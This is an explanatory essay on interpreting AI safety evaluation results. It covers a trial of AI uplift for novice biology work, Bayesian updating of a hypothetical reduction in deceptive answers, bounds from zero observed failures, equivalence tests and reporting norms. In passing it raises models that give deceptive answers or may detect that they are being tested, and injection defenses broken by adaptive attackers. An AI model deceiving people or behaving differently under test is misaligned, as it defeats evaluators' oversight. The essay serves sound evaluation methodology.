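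*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the process of building a virus, using a safer stand-in. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

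Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. The result surprised most of the 77 forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median prediction was 27% with AI and 12% without. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40% and 30%, while people with strong forecasting records predicted 16% and 8%. After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%.

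The trial contradicts the forecasts more firmly when the effect is measured as a difference in success rates than when it is measured as a ratio. The forecasters expected AI to add 15 percentage points, which is outside the rough 95% interval for the observed difference (−9 to +6 points). But they also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, and the trial's 95% interval for that ratio (0.24 to 2.62) includes this value. The data are therefore compatible with AI having doubled a beginner's very low chance of success.

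The trial had too few successes to give a more precise estimate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but with the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, notes in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could swing the main result.

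Finer measures suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome, but it still makes a modest benefit a more plausible reading of the trial than no benefit.

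The trial could understate or overstate the danger outside the laboratory. Participants may have used the models poorly, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for help. But they received a fully equipped laboratory and materials that a real beginner would have to obtain. The models date from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. According to METR's account of the trial, four new leading models appeared while it was running. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million, whereas companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

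The trial ran the AI models without safety classifiers, so it measured the danger before that safeguard was applied. The trial also puts an upper limit on the benefit of a safeguard in this setting, because blocking all AI help can prevent only the successes that AI would have added. A perfect safeguard would have prevented 15 successes per 100 beginners by the forecasters' numbers, but at most about 6 by the trial's.

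A later trial could measure a safeguard's effect by adding a third group that uses the same models with safeguards on. METR says that most of the cost of such trials is fixed and that adding another model is straightforward. But when AI without safeguards makes so little difference to the main outcome, even a perfect safeguard has almost no effect to detect, so the trial would need more capable models or many more participants.

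## How to read a reported effect size

Suppose a company reports that a new training method cuts deceptive answers by 20 percentage points. It tested the original model on 140 prompts and the trained model on another 140, and deceptive answers fell from 56 (40%) to 28 (20%). A reader who wants to know what the method would do elsewhere has to work out what the company measured, then combine the result with earlier findings.

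### What the number refers to

According to *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), a benchmark result depends on the model, the benchmark and its version, the prompting or agent setup, the computing budget, the judge and the date. If a company leaves any of these out, readers cannot tell whether a later study with a different result estimated the same quantity. In their survey, Ulurmak and Kurban avoided comparing numbers from papers whose protocols differed enough to change what was being estimated.

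Readers also need to know whether the 20 points describe only these prompts or all prompts like them. NIST suggests separating the variation between prompts from the variation in a model's answers to the same prompt. If most of the variation is between prompts, running the same ones again adds little information about the others, and the company needs new prompts.

The counterfactual here is the original model, tested with the same kind of prompts and the same grader. Last year's model would be a poor substitute because it would differ in more than the intervention.

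Who built the test also matters. Readers should check whether the test was held out and how many versions of the method the company tried before choosing this one.

How far a result generalizes depends on the test's difficulty and setting. A reduction on fixed prompts is weak evidence of how the intervention would perform against adaptive attackers, and a reduction in English chat may not hold for an agent working in Japanese. For deception, it also matters whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

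### Combining a result with earlier ones

Suppose similar methods have reduced deception by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points between methods. These figures form a prior, which is what a reader would expect of the new method before seeing its result. The sampling error of the new result is

√(0.40 × 0.60/140 + 0.20 × 0.80/140) = 0.053, or 5.3 points

The method's effect probably also varies between settings, such as different products or languages. Suppose the standard deviation of that variation is 6 points. A study in one setting can miss the average effect through chance or because the setting is unusual, and the combined error is √(5.3² + 6²), or about 8 points.

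The updated estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the new result. The weight on the new result is

5² / (5² + 8²) = 25/89 = 0.28

so the updated average effect is 5 + 0.28 × (20 − 5), or about 9 points. Its standard deviation is √(25 × 64/89), or 4.24 points. A prediction for a new setting also has to include the variation between settings, which raises the standard deviation to √(4.24² + 6²), or 7.35. The 95% range is therefore 9.2 ± 1.96 × 7.35, or from about −5 to 24 points. The method will probably help in a new setting, but it could make deception slightly worse.

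The answer depends heavily on the prior.

| Prior average | Prior standard deviation | Updated average | 95% range for a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 9 | −5 to 24 |
| 0 | 5 | 6 | −9 to 20 |
| 10 | 5 | 13 | −2 to 27 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | −6 to 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 14 | −3 to 31 |

The estimate also depends on the question. If the reader wants the effect in the setting the company tested, the variation between settings is part of that effect, so the new result gets a higher weight of (5² + 6²)/(5² + 6² + 5.3²), or 0.68. The estimate is then about 15 points. Both 15 and 9 are reasonable readings of the same 20-point result.

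If a study used 100 times as many prompts in the same setting and got the same 20-point result, the updated average would rise only to about 11 points. Spreading the original number of prompts over four settings would raise it by the same amount.

If the prior is accurate, this calculation already corrects for the winner's curse, so subtracting a further allowance would correct for it twice. But a prior based on published results may itself be inflated. The calculation also does not correct for a biased grader or a test that resembles the training data, and it assumes that the new method is comparable to the earlier ones. A 60-point result would be nearly six standard deviations from the result expected under this prior. That would be a reason to doubt that the methods are comparable, or to look for an error, before averaging the result with the prior.

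### What zero failures means

Suppose a later version of the model gives no deceptive answers in 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is 0.99%. The tests therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1% at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for surgeons who report no complications, which is to estimate the upper limit as roughly 3 divided by the number of patients when there are more than 30.

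A rate of 1% would still mean 10,000 failures in a million conversations. The limit also applies only to prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test, so it doesn't bound the failure rate under a new kind of attack or in another language.

Repeated answers to the same prompt are not independent tests of a model's overall safety. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes a test that sampled three answers per prompt. All three answers were safe for 81.7% of prompt-model combinations, and a small share of the combinations produced most of the failures. Even after three safe answers, the failure rate on a prompt could be as high as 63%. If 300 safe answers come from 30 prompts repeated ten times, and some prompts always cause failures while the rest never do, the upper limit on the overall failure rate is about 10%, instead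 of the 1% that 300 independent tests would give.

Zero failures after training also does not show that the training helped. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a model to compare secret passwords without leaking information through timing. The original and fine-tuned models typically both produced no failures in 2,000 attempts each. Measuring the difference directly took a few hundred thousand attempts in total and confirmed that the training had made failures rarer.

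The more efficient method reverses the change that fine-tuning made to the model's word probabilities and continues past the original model until failures are common. It measures the failure rate there and how fast that rate is changing, then extrapolates back to the fine-tuned model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, which is accurate enough to detect a tenfold improvement but not a 30% one. The method also requires both models' full word probabilities, which outsiders rarely have for commercial products.

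*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of a model, then reweights the answers by how likely the real model is to give them. This method can estimate failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 safe answers from the real model would only rule out rates above about 60 in 10,000.

An upper limit can mislead if a reader treats it as an estimate. Suppose an old filter let through 1 of 100 attacks and a new one let through none of 100. Someone who compares the old filter's observed rate of 1% with the new filter's upper limit of 3% would keep the old filter, even though it performed worse. The old filter's upper limit, calculated the same way, is 4.7%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that mixing methods like this makes comparisons between interventions incoherent.

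*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends using what is already known about the risk instead of a deliberately cautious limit. For example, a reader might expect a failure rate of 0.5% and treat that expectation as equivalent to one failure in 200 tests. After 300 actual tests without a failure, the estimate would be 1/(200 + 300), or 0.2%. The weakness of this approach is that the estimate depends on the reader's initial expectation, which may come from easier tests.

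### Precise and imprecise nulls

A null result does not differ significantly from zero. It may mean that the effect is negligible or that the study was too small to detect it. *PresenceBench* (2026), which tests how models adapt to a user's state, is an example of the second. Models following the intended policy had 6 safety failures in 72 cases, compared with 1 in 72 for unmodified models. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to +15.7 points, so the policy could have had almost no effect on safety or done serious harm. *PresenceBench* makes no claim in either direction.

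Equivalence testing can show that an effect is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose the smallest effect they would care about, such as 2 points, before they see the data. They then test whether the effect is significantly above −2 and significantly below +2. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between those limits. The interval is 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error rate.

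Combined with an ordinary significance test, this gives four possible conclusions. The invented results below all use a margin of 2 points.

| Estimate | Standard error | Differs from zero? | Equivalent to zero? | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.8 | No | Yes | No effect large enough to matter |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | Yes | Yes | A real effect, but a negligible one |
| 7 | 1 | Yes | No | An effect that may matter |
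| 0.3 | 4 | No | No | Undetermined |

The two scaffolds that Gringras found equivalent to no change belong in the second row, because their small effects were also statistically significant. The 1-point change on his factual control was undetermined, because it was neither significant nor shown equivalent to zero.

The conclusion depends on the equivalence margin, so readers should check who chose it and when. Lakens suggests that researchers with no better basis use the smallest effect their study can reliably detect. That is practical for exploratory psychology but a poor rule for safety, because a developer who can afford only a small study could then call a large harm negligible. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from its own data, so it treats them as limits on the size of an effect, not as proof of equivalence. It calls results with very wide limits inconclusive.

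Showing that an intervention has little or no effect takes a large sample. If about 10% of answers are failures with or without the intervention, an evaluation needs about 3,850 separate prompts per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that the failure rates differ by less than 2 percentage points. For a margin of 5 points, it needs about 620. Many reports that a benefit "disappeared" in a follow-up of a few hundred prompts are therefore inconclusive.

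### A standard discount on early results

Readers could cut every early result by a fixed share, such as half. The main argument for this is that past results have been inflated. For example, the average gain from nudges in academic journals would have been less than half as large without selective publication. *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions* (Kraft, 2020) cites 67 programs that the US Department of Education funded because of earlier evidence of success, of which only 12 produced significant positive effects at scale.

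A fixed rule also limits wishful thinking, because people who like a result can usually find a reason not to correct it. It is also useful to outsiders, who often lack the information to estimate a correction for a specific result. A company that knows its readers will halve its figures has more reason to pay for an independent test.

The argument against halving every reported effect is that the size of a drop depends on its cause. Halving would still have greatly overstated the protection from the prompt-injection defenses that stopped 99% of fixed attacks but under 5% of adaptive ones. It would have understated the effect of OpenAI's training in beneficial traits, whose benefit on health questions roughly tripled under a harder test. It is also unclear whether a discount based on studies of nudges or school programs applies to a comparison of two copies of the same model, which has no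 self-selection to correct.

Discounting every result by the same share also fails to account for how precise and how surprising each one is. With the prior from the earlier example, a 20-point result shrinks by 54%, while a 6-point result from an equally precise study shrinks by 12%. A 2-point result rises to about 4, because it is below the average for similar methods. Halving all three would be about right for the 20-point result but would make the other two estimates much too low.

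Heavy discounting can also lead readers to dismiss small benefits that are worth their cost. Suppose a safeguard costs $10,000 a year and prevents failures in 1% of 100,000 annual requests. If each failure does $50 of harm, the safeguard prevents $50,000 of harm a year. It would still be well worth buying if its effect were half as large, and only a discount of more than 80% would change the decision. Calculating this break-even point is often more useful than arguing over the right discount, since many decisions are the same across the whole plausible range.

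Kraft similarly proposes judging the effects of education programs by their cost and by how easily the programs can expand. Free school breakfasts raised mathematics scores by 0.09 standard deviations for at most about $200 per pupil. Intensive tutoring raised them by 0.23 for more than $2,500. Both effects are small or negligible by the usual convention, but breakfast produced about five times as much improvement per dollar. It is also easier to expand because it doesn't require hiring skilled tutors.

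Kraft's benchmarks come from 747 randomized trials with a median effect of 0.10. He calls an effect of 0.20 or more large and one below 0.05 small. His later paper, *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (Kraft, 2023), reports that 36% of effects from such trials were below 0.05 and warns against dismissing incremental improvements as trivial. AI safety has no comparable collection of unselected results from which to set its own benchmarks.

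By the same reasoning, different safety techniques should probably meet different standards. A change to a model's training reaches every user at little extra cost, so a 1-point benefit can be worth having if the change does not make the model refuse more harmless requests. An oversight protocol that needs a skilled person to judge each answer is closer to tutoring and has to achieve much more to justify its cost. An expensive safeguard with a small effect may still be worthwhile if it reduces the risk of rare catastrophic harms, but its value then depends on estimates of harm that are far less certain than the effect size.

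A default discount is easiest to defend when a reader knows only that a developer has announced a large benefit. Once the report includes the sample size, the number of versions tried and the kind of attacker, it is better to correct for specific weaknesses in those areas.

### Norms for reporting

Researchers often don't publish the details readers need to make such corrections. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

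*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes eight principles, including preregistration, reporting of null results, claims no stronger than the evidence, and independent attempts to break a result. The requirements increase with the stakes. Exploratory work would need little more than clear labels and a list of uncertainties, while a claim that a method reduces deception would need hostile testing or an independent replication. Claims that justify releasing a model would have to meet all eight. Researchers could restrict dangerous material to vetted reviewers or delay its release, provided they recorded what they withheld and why.

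The evidence that current practice falls short is thin. Navaie's pilot covered only ten papers, and one person coded them all. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim, which puts the 95% upper limit on the share of papers that do at 27.8%. A practice found in a quarter of papers would be fairly common, so this result does not establish Navaie's conclusion that independent verification cannot be common in the field. The measure also misses replications done after a paper was published, which is when most happen. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their limitations. A study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is in progress.

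Navaie also scored eight influential papers against the code, from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second coder checked three of them and agreed on 83% of the scores. The papers were not a random sample. In the text, Navaie describes independent verification as near zero in every group, but the table shows averages of 0.75 to 1 in three of the four groups. Only full reporting and structured accounts of uncertainty scored zero throughout.

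Full reporting is probably the most valuable of the eight for readers of effect sizes, because it directly reduces the selection behind the winner's curse. The large heart trials that registered their main outcomes in advance are suggestive evidence that it helps, although other changes happened at the same time. The case for independent testing is stronger in AI, where adaptive attackers have repeatedly broken defenses that passed their developers' own tests.

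Navaie acknowledges that a company adopting the code alone would bear costs its competitors avoid, and suggests that conferences, funders and regulators require everyone to follow it. One proposal is for funders to set aside 5% to 10% of their safety research budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims. Companies could also comply in form only, so the code includes random audits and a lottery to decide which major claims face independent testing.

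Nobody has yet shown that papers following the code hold up better than others. Navaie proposes comparing matched papers, then running a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts the requirements for only some projects. Until then, Navaie says, the code is a well-specified proposal and not a validated intervention.
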